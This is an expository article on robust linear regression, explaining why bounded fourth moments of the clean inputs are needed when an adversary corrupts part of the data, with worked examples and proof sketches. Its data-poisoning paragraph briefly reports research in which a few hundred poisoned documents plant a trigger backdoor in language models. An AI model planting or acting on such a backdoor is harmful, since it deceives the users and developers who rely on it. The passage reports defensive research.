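# Bounded fourth moments of the inputs in robust learning from contaminated data: what the assumption gives and where it fails

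## Regression on contaminated data and the role of the inputs

Robust statistics studies how to learn from a sample when part of it is wrong. The errors may come from faulty instruments, careless labelling, or someone who wants the learning to fail. Under a typical theorem, a method comes close to the truth as long as the wrong part is a small fraction of the data and the clean part behaves well. For methods that predict one quantity from others, "behaves well" very often means that the clean inputs have bounded fourth moments. Roughly, this means that the spread of the inputs in every direction does not come mostly from a few extreme values. Researchers also call the condition hypercontractivity, and *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) describes it as a standard assumption.

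The assumption that the inputs have bounded fourth moments determines which data sets the theorems cover. Linear regression is a useful example because we can compute the assumption's effect exactly.

### The linear model and least squares

Linear regression predicts a number y, called the response, from a list of d numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called the inputs, features or covariates. The model is y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + e, where ⟨w*, x⟩ is the sum w*₁x₁ + … + w*_d x_d, w* is the unknown list of weights that the learner tries to estimate, and e is noise that averages to zero. With a single input, w* is the slope of a line through the origin.

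Least squares is the usual way to estimate w*. It chooses the w that minimizes the average of ½(y − ⟨w, x⟩)² over the data points, where y − ⟨w, x⟩ is the residual, the amount by which the prediction misses. The gradient of a point's loss, the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the weights, is minus the residual times the input, or −(y − ⟨w, x⟩)x. At the least-squares solution, the gradients of all the points sum to zero. When x is a single number, this gives w = Σxy / Σx².

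A data point's influence on the fit depends on the product of its residual and its input, so either one can make that influence large. Most of what follows comes from this product.

The k-th moment of a random number z is the average of z^k, written E z^k. If z has mean zero, its second moment is its variance. The fourth moment gives far more weight to rare large values than the second does. For example, a number that is +1 or −1 with equal chance has variance 1 and fourth moment 1. A number that is 0 in 99% of cases and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal chance also has variance 1 (a hundredth of 100), but its fourth moment is 100 (a hundredth of 10,000).

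### Models of contamination

The contaminated fraction ε is the share of training points that may be arbitrary. It must be below one half, since otherwise the contaminated points could equal or outnumber the clean ones. This definition does not specify who chooses the contaminated points or how much they know.

In Huber contamination, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each data point is an independent draw from a mixture. With probability 1 − ε it comes from the clean distribution, and with probability ε it comes from another distribution that the learner knows nothing about. The good points are still a fair sample from the clean distribution.

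Bahng and Zhang (2026) define strong contamination in *Robust Statistics*, notes from a lecture at MIT. First, n points are drawn independently from the clean distribution. An adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows the entire sample and the learner's algorithm, then replaces any εn of the points with arbitrary values. The learner receives the resulting sample without being told which points were replaced. Unlike in Huber's model, the adversary can delete clean points, including the few that might have exposed the fakes. Bahng and Zhang also sketch a proof that a method that works under strong contamination still works when there is no adversary and the true distribution merely differs from the assumed one by a fraction of about ε.

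In a milder model, response-only contamination, the adversary can change the responses y but not the inputs. Much of the earlier work on robust regression assumes this model.

Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training examples, is the security motive for studying contaminated data. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, separates attacks that flip labels from "clean-label" attacks, which perturb the features and leave the labels unchanged. This is close to the distinction between corrupting y and corrupting x. Clean-label attacks are harder to spot by inspection. An attacker does not need special access to the data. *SAGE* cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset pointed to. Much smaller shares can do damage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require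 a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. Regression theorems do not cover such models, but strong contamination describes the same threat, in which an attacker carefully chooses a few bad examples.

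### What one far-out input can do

For the five clean data points (−2, −1.9), (−1, −1.2), (0, 0.1), (1, 0.8) and (2, 2.1), which have one input each, Σxy = 10 and Σx² = 10, so least squares gives a slope of 1.

Suppose an adversary may corrupt only the response of one of the five data points. Changing the last point from (2, 2.1) to (2, 1000) moves the least-squares slope to 200.58, so least squares is fragile even when the inputs are clean. The classical remedy is the Huber loss, which equals the squared loss for small residuals and grows only linearly beyond a threshold γ. This limits the residual's factor in the gradient to at most γ in absolute value. With γ = 1, the Huber slope on the corrupted data is 1.3, and it stays at 1.3 even if the corrupted response is a million instead of a thousand.

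Suppose the adversary also corrupts the input, replacing the middle point, (0, 0.1), which had no effect on the slope, with (10, −50). A point whose input lies far from the rest, like this one, is called a leverage point.

| Data | Least-squares slope | Huber slope (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Five clean points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 2.1) becomes (2, 1000) | 200.58 | 1.30 |
| (0, 0.1) becomes (10, −50) | −4.45 | −4.94 |
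| (0, 0.1) becomes (10, −5000) | −454.45 | −499.94 |

The Huber loss does slightly worse than least squares here. Its gradient caps the residual at 1 but then multiplies it by x, which is not capped. The four clean points can together contribute at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 to the gradient in absolute value, while the planted point can contribute up to 10. The contributions must sum to zero at the solution, so the planted point's residual can be at most 0.6, and the line passes within 0.6 of that point whatever response the adversary chooses. Least absolute deviations, another classical method, which minimises the sum of |y − wx|, sends the line exactly through the planted point.

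Pensia and colleagues recall the old result that a single point with a corrupted input and response can have an unbounded effect on the Huber estimator, least absolute deviations, and convex estimators of that family generally.

People expected capping residuals to work in regression because it works for the problem Huber started from, estimating the centre of a set of numbers. There every data point in effect has the same input, x = 1, so capping the residual caps the whole gradient. The lecture notes for a *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) show that, in this case, the variance of the estimate stays bounded under symmetric contamination, whatever the contaminating distribution. In regression x varies, so capping the residual no longer caps the gradient.

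In the example, fitting the line and then discarding the points that fit badly removes the wrong points. Under the Huber slope of −4.94, the planted point has a residual of 0.6 in absolute value, while the uncontaminated points have residuals between 5.7 and 12. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) confirmed in experiments that this also happens outside toy examples, where outliers that jointly distort a model often have a lower loss under it than the real data do.

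### Why the clean inputs need an assumption

The remaining option is to discard points whose inputs lie too far out before fitting anything. Pensia and colleagues do a careful version of this, then run Huber regression on what is left. The cutoff is hard to choose, because a point at x = 10 may be uncontaminated. If it is, it is the most informative point in the sample about the slope, since the noise in y is no larger there than elsewhere and the effect of the slope is ten times what it is at x = 1.

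This advantage holds when the adversary cannot alter the inputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies normally distributed inputs where each response is corrupt with probability ε, regardless of its input. Under Huber contamination, the best achievable error in w is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), where σ is the size of the noise, and only the first term shrinks as data accumulate. With clean inputs, the second term shrinks too, though very slowly. The paper's estimator achieves this improvement by relying on the points with large projections, which robust methods usually trim. For a family of bell-shaped distributions, the paper shows that heavier tails in the inputs make the error fall faster. It also gives strong evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve the improvement. The benefit disappears once the adversary can forge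 inputs, because the adversary can place forged points in the tail as easily as real ones occur there.

Without some assumption about the clean inputs, the problem cannot be solved. In the earlier example, the input x is 0 in 99% of cases and ±10 otherwise. Suppose a learner receives 1,000 records, of which 990 have x = 0. In those records y is pure noise and carries no information about the slope. In the other ten, y is close to −5x.

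The true slope may be −5, with no records corrupted, or it may be +5, with an adversary who can corrupt 1% of the records having rewritten the responses of the ten informative records. The data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart, and whatever slope the learner reports is wrong by at least 5 in one of them. With slopes of ±500, the error would be at least 500. Collecting more data does not help as long as the informative records make up at most a fraction ε of the total, because the adversary can then rewrite all of them.

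The adversary's trick fails when the inputs are ±1, because every record then carries information about the slope, and rewriting 1% of them leaves the other 99% in agreement. These inputs have the same mean and variance as those for which the trick works, so an assumption about the variance cannot separate the solvable case from the hopeless one. Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, proved that no guarantee is possible without an assumption on the distribution. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, proved that assuming a bounded covariance is not enough, even when the responses contain no noise. Contamination is the reason such assumptions are needed. Klivans and colleagues note that on clean data with bounded responses and no noise, the error of least squares goes to zero whatever the distribution of the inputs.

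The fourth moment distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 for the harmless input and 100 for the dangerous one. If the fourth moment of the clean inputs is known in advance to be at most, say, 3, then a sample in which 1% of the inputs sit at ±10 cannot be a typical clean sample, and the learner can justifiably discard those points. But it will also discard them when they are genuine. Huber was uneasy about this. Pensia and colleagues quote a passage from his textbook arguing that a statistician should disentangle a sizeable minority group from the rest of the data rather than suppress it.

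### The work the condition does in proofs

The condition does three separate jobs in the proofs, and it is worth keeping them apart because they fail in different circumstances.

An adversary who overwrites a fraction ε of the honest points destroys the information those points held about w*, which in the example with ±10 was all of it. A bounded fourth moment limits this loss by guaranteeing that any small fraction of the clean points holds only a small part of the information in every direction. Bakshi and Prasad apply this to two data distributions that agree except on a fraction ε, using the higher moments of the inputs to bound what the disagreement can contribute.

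The bounded fourth moment assumption also bounds the variance of the gradients. Many robust algorithms look for outliers among the gradients of the data points, which works only if the gradients of the uncontaminated points are not too spread out. For an uncontaminated point, the residual is e + ⟨w* − w, x⟩, so the gradient is −(e + ⟨w* − w, x⟩)x. This has a term quadratic in x, so its variance depends on the fourth moments of x.

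Finally, the bounded fourth moment assumption gives concentration, meaning that averages over a finite sample come close to averages over the whole distribution. A learner has to estimate the covariance of the inputs by averaging products over n points. How much this average fluctuates depends on the variance of those products, which involves fourth moments of the inputs. *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, warns that bounded second moments alone do not guarantee that the covariance of a finite sample will concentrate at all.

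## What a bounded fourth moment says, and which distributions have one

For inputs x with mean zero, the fourth-moment constant C is the smallest number for which

E⟨v, x⟩⁴ ≤ C (E⟨v, x⟩²)²

holds for every direction v. The projection ⟨v, x⟩ is a single random number, a weighted sum of the features. Statisticians call the ratio of a mean-zero number's fourth moment to the square of its variance its kurtosis, so C is the largest kurtosis of any weighted sum of the features. It is at least 1, because the average of z⁴ is at least the square of the average of z². A single feature has C = 1 only if its absolute value never varies.

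The inequality has to hold in every direction because the learner's error can lie in any direction. If the estimate is w and the truth is w*, their predictions on an input x differ by ⟨w − w*, x⟩, which depends on x only through its projection onto w − w*. Nobody knows this direction in advance, and the adversary helps to choose it.

The right-hand side contains the variance in the same direction, so C does not depend on units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies both sides by 10¹² and leaves C unchanged.

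A theorem also needs a single number C that holds for every distribution it covers. Any one distribution with finite fourth moments has a finite C, so requiring only that C be finite adds very little. For example, a feature that is ±1 with total probability p and 0 otherwise has a finite C for every p above zero, but C grows without limit as p shrinks, so no single bound covers all such features. Pensia and colleagues note that users of their method must supply an upper bound on C, because the amount of filtering depends on it.

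### The constant for standard distributions

For a single feature, C takes two averages and a division.

| Distribution of z | E z² | E z⁴ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 with equal chance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1.8 |
| Standard normal | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace (density proportional to e^(−∣z∣)) | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 5/3 | 25 | 9 |
| ±1 with total probability p, otherwise 0 | p | p | 1/p |

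Student's t is a family of bell-shaped distributions whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. The density falls off like |z|^(−ν−1), so the fourth moment is finite only if ν > 4. In that range C = 3(ν − 2)/(ν − 4), which is 4 at ν = 10, 6 at ν = 6, 9 at ν = 5 and 63 at ν = 4.1. When 2 < ν ≤ 4, the variance is finite but C is infinite.

The values of C for the normal and t distributions also hold in many dimensions. Every projection of a multivariate normal vector is normal, whatever its covariance matrix Σ, so C = 3. Every projection of a multivariate t vector is a rescaled t with the same ν, so the formula above still applies.

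In the last row, p = 1% gives C = 100, as in the earlier example where the input was ±10 in 1% of cases. C depends only on how rare the nonzero values are, not on their size. Rare features in real data more often take the values 0 and 1. After subtracting the mean, such a feature has kurtosis 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is about 98 at p = 1%. More complicated functions of such bits show a similar dependence. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026), a paper on constraint satisfaction problems, uses a classical inequality of this type for polynomials of biased bits, with a constant that depends only on how far p is from 0 and 1.

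### Why checking each feature is not enough

If the features are independent, checking them one at a time is enough. Let κᵢ be the kurtosis of feature i, and let sᵢ be the share of the projection's variance that comes from it, so that the shares add up to 1. Expand the fourth power of the sum. Any term that contains some feature to the power one or three averages to zero, and what remains gives

kurtosis of ⟨v, x⟩ = 3 + Σ (κᵢ − 3) sᵢ².

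If some feature has a kurtosis of 3 or more, the worst direction is the single feature with the largest kurtosis. If all of them are below 3, spreading the weight across several features brings the kurtosis up towards 3 but never past it. For m independent ±1 coins, the largest kurtosis is 3 − 2/m, which equal weights give. *Hypercontractive Inequality for Pseudo-Boolean Functions of Bounded Fourier Width* (2011) contains the same bound as a special case of a result about polynomials.

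The sum of squared shares also limits how far the projection can be from a normal distribution. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of lecture notes, gives a version of the central limit theorem for independent mean-zero random variables whose kurtosis is at most B. When their variances σᵢ² sum to 1, the distribution function of the sum differs from the normal one by at most a constant times √(B Σσᵢ⁴). So if the features are independent and have moderate kurtosis, a direction that mixes many of them evenly is nearly normal, and the directions that could be far from normal lie close to a single feature.

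When features are dependent, their difference can have a much larger kurtosis than either feature. Suppose two ±1 coins agree in 99% of records, like two sensors that measure the same thing. Each has kurtosis 1, the lowest possible value. Their difference is 0 in 99% of records and ±2 in the rest, so its kurtosis is 100. The kurtosis can be even larger with normal features. Let x₁ be standard normal, and let x₂ equal −x₁ with probability 1%, independently of x₁, and x₁ otherwise. Both features are standard normal, but x₁ − x₂ has kurtosis 300.

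Large kurtosis can also arise in a direction with plenty of variance, unlike the difference between near-duplicate features in both examples above. Suppose a hundred features are independent fair ±1 coin flips in 99% of records. In the remaining 1%, all hundred equal 1 or all equal −1, with equal probability. The sum of the features has variance 199 and fourth moment 1,029,502, so its kurtosis is 26. Yet every feature is always ±1, and the variance along unit vectors ranges only from 0.99 to 1.99. Data in which an occasional event moves all the features together will behave this way, and per-feature statistics will not reveal it.

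### Relative and absolute forms

The definition above is the relative form, because it compares the fourth moment in each direction with the variance in that direction. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas and colleagues use a weaker, absolute form for linear regression, assuming that the variance is at most σ² in every direction and that E⟨v, x⟩⁴ ≤ Cσ⁴ for every unit vector v. This form compares the fourth moment in each direction with the largest variance allowed in any direction.

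The relative form implies the absolute form with the same C. The converse fails, as the rare feature shows. Let x₁ be standard normal, and let x₂ be independent of x₁, equal to 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each and 0 otherwise. The largest variance in any direction is 1. The fourth moment along the unit vector (cos θ, sin θ) is 3cos⁴θ + 6p cos²θ sin²θ + p sin⁴θ, which never exceeds 3. So the absolute form holds with C = 3 for every p, but the smallest C for which the relative form holds is 1/p when p < 1/3.

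That looks like a bargain, but the cost comes back in the theorem. To bound the error in the weights, Diakonikolas and colleagues require the smallest eigenvalue γ of Σ, which is the smallest variance in any direction, to be at least a constant times σ√(Cε). The error bound then has γ in the denominator:

‖ŵ − w*‖ = O((√(ξε) + ε)/γ),

where ŵ is the estimate and ξ bounds the variance of the noise. Here γ = p. If 1% of the data are contaminated and the unstated constant is 1, γ has to be at least 0.17, and a feature that is active in 1% of records has γ = 0.01. For the theorem to apply to that feature, the contaminated share would have to fall to about one record in 30,000.

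They also have a guarantee without γ, for the case where w* has length at most r. It bounds the excess squared loss of the predictions by a quantity that includes √C r²√ε. In the example this term is about 0.17r², again with the constant set to 1. If the true weight on the rare feature is r and the learner reports −r, the excess loss is p(2r)² = 0.04r². This is well within the bound, so the guarantee can hold even when the learner gives the rare feature's weight the wrong sign.

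Unlike the relative form, the absolute form depends on units. Dividing the rare feature by √p to give it variance 1, like its neighbour, raises the absolute constant from 3 to 1/p. When the covariance matrix is the identity, as Pensia and colleagues assume in most of their results, the two forms are the same. If the absolute constant is C and the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is γ, the relative constant is at most Cσ⁴/γ². This bound can be much too large. In the example it is 3/p², while the actual relative constant is 1/p.

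### Which operations preserve the bound

A linear map A cannot increase C, because the projection of Ax on v equals the projection of x on Aᵀv, and the bound already covers every direction of x. This covers rotating the data, dropping features, rescaling them, and adding weighted sums of existing features as new columns. An invertible map leaves C unchanged, so, as Klivans and colleagues point out, the relative condition does not depend on the condition number of Σ, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

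They describe the condition as invariant under affine maps, which include shifts, but their definition does not subtract the mean, so a shift can change the ratio of the fourth moment to the squared second moment. For example, adding 1 to the rare ±1 feature with p = 1% lowers the ratio from 100 to 1.05. This does not make the learning problem easier, because most regressions include an intercept, a column that is always 1, and subtracting that column from the shifted feature recovers the old rare feature, with its ratio of 100. The definition used here avoids this problem by requiring mean zero, and Bakshi and Prasad avoid it by subtracting the mean inside the inequality.

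Adding independent parts is also safe. Let a and b be the projections of two independent mean-zero vectors with constants C₁ and C₂, and let A and B be the variances of a and b. Then

E(a + b)⁴ = E a⁴ + 6AB + E b⁴ ≤ C₁A² + 6AB + C₂B² ≤ max(C₁, C₂, 3)(A + B)².

The same computation applies when two independent groups of features are joined into one vector. Bakshi and Prasad mean such product distributions when they say that "products" preserve the condition. Multiplying one feature by another is a different operation and can raise C sharply.

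Bakshi and Prasad list weighted mixtures among the operations that preserve the condition, which is correct if the constant is allowed to change. If each component satisfies the inequality with constant C, without subtracting the component's own mean, and the smallest mixing weight is π, then the mixture satisfies it with constant C/π. To see why, let sⱼ be the second moment of component j in some direction and πⱼ its weight. The mixture's fourth moment is at most C Σπⱼsⱼ², and each πⱼsⱼ² equals (πⱼsⱼ)²/πⱼ, so the sum is at most (Σπⱼsⱼ)²/π. The rare feature attains this bound, since it is a mixture of a coin with weight p and the constant 0 with weight 1 − p.

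*Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017) treats an equal mixture of q normal distributions with identity covariance and arbitrary centres, and its constant also grows with q. The argument above gives C ≤ 3q for the fourth moment when the overall mean is zero. Growth of this order is unavoidable, because if one cluster out of a hundred is far from the rest, the mixture behaves like a 0/1 feature that equals 1 with probability 1%, which raises C to about 98.

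If each component has constant at most C, and the components' second moments stay within a factor R of each other in every direction, the mixture's constant is at most CR, however unequal the weights. A small subgroup does no harm if its inputs resemble the rest. But if one record in a hundred comes from a normal source with ten times the standard deviation of the rest, the mixture's constant is about 77.

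### How the condition differs from its neighbours

**Bounded inputs.** The kurtosis of a projection is at most its largest squared value divided by its variance, because z⁴ is at most z² times the largest value of z². A cap on the inputs therefore guarantees a small kurtosis only where the variance is not small compared with the cap. The rare ±1 feature never exceeds 1 but has C = 1/p, while the normal distribution is unbounded and has C = 3. Klivans and colleagues say that product distributions on bounded domains satisfy the condition with "C a fixed constant". No single constant works for all such distributions, because independent rare features form a product distribution on a bounded domain. Elsewhere they restrict the claim to product distributions with "bounded marginals", and the claim does need some restriction that keeps the features from being too rare.

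A random number is **sub-Gaussian** if its tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. In terms of moments, there is a constant K such that E z^(2r) ≤ (K r E z²)^r for every positive whole number r. Setting r = 2 gives a fourth-moment bound. The converse fails for the Laplace distribution, which has C = 6 but whose moments E z^(2r) = (2r)! grow too fast for any K. Pensia and colleagues emphasize this difference because much earlier work on contaminated responses assumed sub-Gaussian inputs. Many texts define sub-Gaussian tails on an absolute scale, without reference to the variance. Under that definition, every input bounded by 1 is sub-Gaussian, including the rare feature, so the definition gives no useful bound on C.

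**Higher moments.** Bakshi and Prasad define hypercontractivity up to an even number k to mean that every even moment up to the k-th stays below a constant times the matching power of the variance. A larger k is a stronger assumption and allows a smaller error. Student's t with five degrees of freedom satisfies it only up to k = 4, since its sixth moment is infinite. Independent ±1 coins satisfy it for every k. The Bonami–Beckner inequality, restated in *Subspace Uncertainty and Sharp Sampling Thresholds on the Boolean Cube* (2026), gives (E|h|^k)^(1/k) ≤ √(k−1) (E h²)^(1/2) for a weighted sum h of such coins. At k = 4 the resulting constant is 9, three times the one from the direct calculation, so general-purpose inequalities can badly overstate C.

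**Anti-concentration** limits how often a projection can be close to zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues define it by requiring that at most a share of order δ of the inputs lie within distance δ of any hyperplane, and for classification they combine it with a bound on second moments alone. A bounded fourth moment gives a much weaker version. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E z² is at most √(E z⁴ · P(z ≠ 0)), so every projection with positive variance is nonzero with probability at least 1/C. This rules out a case that Pensia and colleagues describe, in which the covariance matrix is the identity but every sampled input is very probably zero. A projection can still be zero most of the time. For example, the difference of two independent fair coins has C = 2 and is zero in half of all records. Anti-concentration also does not imply a bounded fourth moment. A t distribution with three degrees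 of freedom is anti-concentrated, because it puts little mass near any point, but its C is infinite.

### Translating between papers

The same inequality appears in several forms in the literature, and the letter C does not always stand for the same quantity. In the table, z is a mean-zero projection, and the last two columns give each work's constant for normal inputs and for the ±1 feature with p = 1%.

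| Work | Inequality | C in this notation | Normal | 1% feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Analysis of Boolean Functions* | E z⁴ ≤ B(E z²)² | B | 3 | 100 |
| Klivans and colleagues | E z⁴ ≤ K²(E z²)² | K² | 1.73 | 10 |
| Bakshi and Prasad | E z⁴ ≤ (K E z²)² | K² | 1.73 | 10 |
| Pensia and colleagues | (E z⁴)^(1/4) ≤ σ₄(E z²)^(1/2) | σ₄⁴ | 1.32 | 3.16 |
| *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* | E z⁴ ≤ (2K E z²)² | 4K² | 0.87 | 5 |

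The table omits the constant in *Sever* because converting it also requires the eigenvalues of Σ. The names of the conditions vary too. *SoS Degree Reduction with Applications to Clustering and Robust Moment Estimation* (2021) gives "certifiably subgaussian" and "certifiably hypercontractive" as two names for one condition. "Certifiable" means that the moment bounds have a short algebraic proof that an algorithm can use.

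Confusing the notations can make a threshold wrong by a large factor. The main theorem of Klivans and colleagues applies when the contaminated fraction is below c/K² for some fixed number c. In the notation used here, that bound is c/C, so the limit for the 1% feature is c times 1%. Substituting C = 100 for K would give c times 0.01%.

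## Why losing a small fraction of the data does little harm, and why bounded variance is not enough

Klivans and colleagues limit the contaminated fraction to a constant divided by C because C controls how much of the information about the slope can sit in a small part of the data. The limit follows from this by a short calculation.

### How much variance a small part of the data can carry

Pick a direction v and write z = ⟨v, x⟩ for the projection of a clean input. Let A be any event of probability ε, such as "the adversary overwrote this record", and write E[z²; A] for the part of the average E z² that comes from A. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the square root of the product of the two average squares. Here it gives

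E[z²; A] ≤ √(E z⁴) · √ε ≤ √(Cε) · E z².

So a fraction ε of the clean data accounts for at most a share √(Cε) of the variance in any direction, however the adversary chooses the records. In least squares with one input and noise of variance σ², the estimated slope has variance σ²/Σx², so the information about the slope is proportional to Σx², the spread of the inputs. The bound therefore limits how much of that information an adversary can remove by deleting records.

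With normal inputs (C = 3) and ε = 1%, the adversary can remove at most 17% of the second moment of z. With C = 100 the bound is 100%, so it gives no guarantee. The table compares the bound with the actual loss when the adversary deletes the 1% of records with the largest |z|, which is the most damaging choice.

| Distribution of z | C | Bound on the lost share | Actual lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
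| ±1 with equal chance | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Normal | 3 | 17% | 8.4% |
| Laplace | 6 | 24% | 16% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 30% | 18% |
| ±1 with total probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | infinite | none | 36% |

For the normal distribution, the bound is about twice the actual loss when 1% of the data is deleted, and the ratio grows as ε shrinks. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) quotes a lemma for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, under which deleting a fraction ε changes the second moment in every direction by only about ε, up to logarithmic factors. But an argument that uses only C cannot do much better than Cauchy–Schwarz. Applying the inequality to z² − E z² instead of z² improves the bound slightly, to ε + √((C − 1)ε(1 − ε)), which is 15.1% for C = 3 and ε = 1%. A feature that equals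 ±3.88 in 1% of records and ±0.93 in the rest has kurtosis 3 and loses exactly that share of its second moment when those 1% of records are deleted.

Some papers don't bound moments and instead assume directly that losing a small fraction of the data does little harm. *Resilience* (2017), by Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, gave the property its name, calling a data set resilient if deleting any small fraction of it barely moves its mean. *Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* (2023) adapts this to regression. Its definition requires the averages of four quantities to stay close to their proper values in every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − α of the good points: the inputs, their squares in every direction, the squared noise, and the product of noise and input. A bounded fourth moment is one way to guarantee the condition on the squares, with a tolerance of order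 √(Cα).

### How often a direction is informative

The deletion inequality also works in reverse. If a small part of the data cannot carry much of the variance, then the part that carries half of it cannot be small. Let P be the probability that z² exceeds half its average. The records where z² is below that level contribute at most half of E z², so the others contribute at least half. By the deletion inequality they contribute at most √(CP) · E z². Hence √(CP) ≥ 1/2, or

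P(z² > ½E z²) ≥ 1/(4C).

This is a case of the Paley–Zygmund inequality. It guarantees at least 8.3% for normal inputs, where the true figure is 48%, and at least 0.25% for the feature that is active in 1% of records, where the true figure is 1%.

A lower bound of this kind is enough to settle the easiest version of robust regression, in which the noise never exceeds τ in absolute value. Suppose the adversary overwrites a fraction ε of the records, and let w be any weight vector that fits all but a fraction ε of the observed records to within τ. The true w* is one such vector. At least a fraction 1 − 2ε of the clean records were not overwritten and are also fit by w, and on those records the predictions of w and w* differ by at most 2τ. If 2ε < 1/(4C), then by the lower bound the squared difference exceeds half its average on some of those records. So the prediction-norm error, which is the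 root mean squared difference in predictions on clean inputs, is below 2√2·τ, or about 2.8τ.

Without noise, the learner recovers w* exactly if ε < 1/(2C). A weight vector that fits all but a fraction ε of the observed records disagrees with w* on at most a fraction 2ε of the clean ones. But if the two vectors differed in a direction with positive variance, they would disagree with probability at least 1/C, which is more than 2ε. The threshold cannot be raised. For a feature that is active with probability p, C = 1/p and the threshold is p/2. At p/2 the adversary can flip the responses in half of the active records, and both signs of the slope then fit the data equally well. In the earlier example with ten such records in a thousand, rewriting five would have been enough.

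### Why nearby problems have nearby solutions

Real noise is rarely bounded, and a moderate residual is not enough to tell whether a record is clean. The general argument therefore compares whole distributions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, one can draw a record from each distribution jointly so that the two records are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. We call these identical draws the shared part.

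Let D₁ and D₂ be two distributions of records (x, y) within ε of each other, and suppose the inputs of each have a fourth-moment constant of at most C. Let w₁ and w₂ be their least-squares solutions, with residuals r₁ = y − ⟨w₁, x⟩ and r₂ = y − ⟨w₂, x⟩. Let σ₁² be the mean of r₁² under D₁, and σ₂² the mean of r₂² under D₂. The two solutions' predictions on an input x differ by z = ⟨w₂ − w₁, x⟩ = r₁ − r₂. The aim is to show that z is small.

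1. On the shared part both distributions have the same records, so E[z²; shared] = E[r₁z; shared] − E[r₂z; shared].
2. The gradient vanishes at a least-squares solution, which means that r₁ is uncorrelated with every projection of x under D₁. So E[r₁z] = 0 under D₁, and whatever the shared part contributes to this average, the rest of D₁ must cancel. The same holds for r₂ under D₂.
3. It follows that E[z²; shared] is at most |E₁[r₁z; rest]| + |E₂[r₂z; rest]|, where the subscripts indicate the distribution. The right-hand side now involves only events of probability ε.
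4. Let s be the root mean square of z under D₁ or D₂, whichever is larger. By the deletion inequality, the shared part retains at least (1 − √(Cε))s² of the average of z².
5. By Cauchy–Schwarz, applied twice, |E₁[r₁z; rest]| ≤ √ε · (E r₁⁴)^(1/4) · (E z⁴)^(1/4). If the residuals have kurtosis at most K, this is at most √ε · (CK)^(1/4) · σ₁s. The term for D₂ has the same bound with σ₂ in place of σ₁.

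Dividing by s gives

s ≤ (CK)^(1/4) · (σ₁ + σ₂) · √ε / (1 − √(Cε)).

The proof by Bakshi and Prasad uses the same ingredients and gives the same dependence on ε, C and K, with an unspecified constant factor. Step 4 uses the bound on the inputs' fourth moments to show that the shared part still contains information about the direction in which the two solutions differ, and step 5 uses it to limit the influence of the unshared part.

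The learner searches for a distribution D₂ that satisfies the assumptions and lies within ε of the observed data, and reports its least-squares solution. The adversary's planted records appear nowhere in this calculation because D₂ is not the contaminated distribution. The true distribution meets both conditions, so the search always has a solution, and any distribution it finds lies within 2ε of the true one. Planted records can remain in D₂ only to the extent that they fit into a distribution satisfying the assumptions. Among the candidates, the learner can choose the one with the smallest mean squared residual, so that σ₂ ≤ σ₁.

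For normal inputs and normal noise (C = K = 3), contamination of 1% gives a distance of 2% and an error of at most 0.65σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Reducing the contamination by a factor of 100, to 0.01%, lowers the bound on the error by a factor of about 13, to 0.05σ.

With a finite sample, D₁ is the uniform distribution over the n clean records and D₂ is a uniform distribution over n candidate records. The clean sample must then satisfy the moment bounds, which requires n to be large enough. Because the search runs over all possible data sets, the argument settles only whether the contaminated data determine the answer (identifiability) and does not provide a usable algorithm.

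Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019) generalize this argument in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*. They call the part that the two distributions share a midpoint, because deleting a fraction ε of either distribution can produce it. For an arbitrary loss function, they need two conditions. The best parameters for the full distribution must still do well after any such deletion, and parameters that do well after a deletion must also do well on the full distribution. In regression, the second condition fails when the deleted records held all the information about some direction.

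### What the argument requires of the noise

The derivation does not assume that the data follow a linear model. For any joint distribution with finite second moments, w₁ is the best linear predictor and r₁ is its residual. r₁ may depend on x, for example when the true relation is curved or when the noise in the response varies with x. Step 5 does need the residuals to have kurtosis bounded by K.

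If the noise is independent of the inputs, this requirement disappears. Then E r₁²z² is the product σ₁² · E z², and one application of Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the term by √ε · σ₁s, using only the variance of the noise. (With a fourth moment as well, independence improves the rate to ε^(3/4).)

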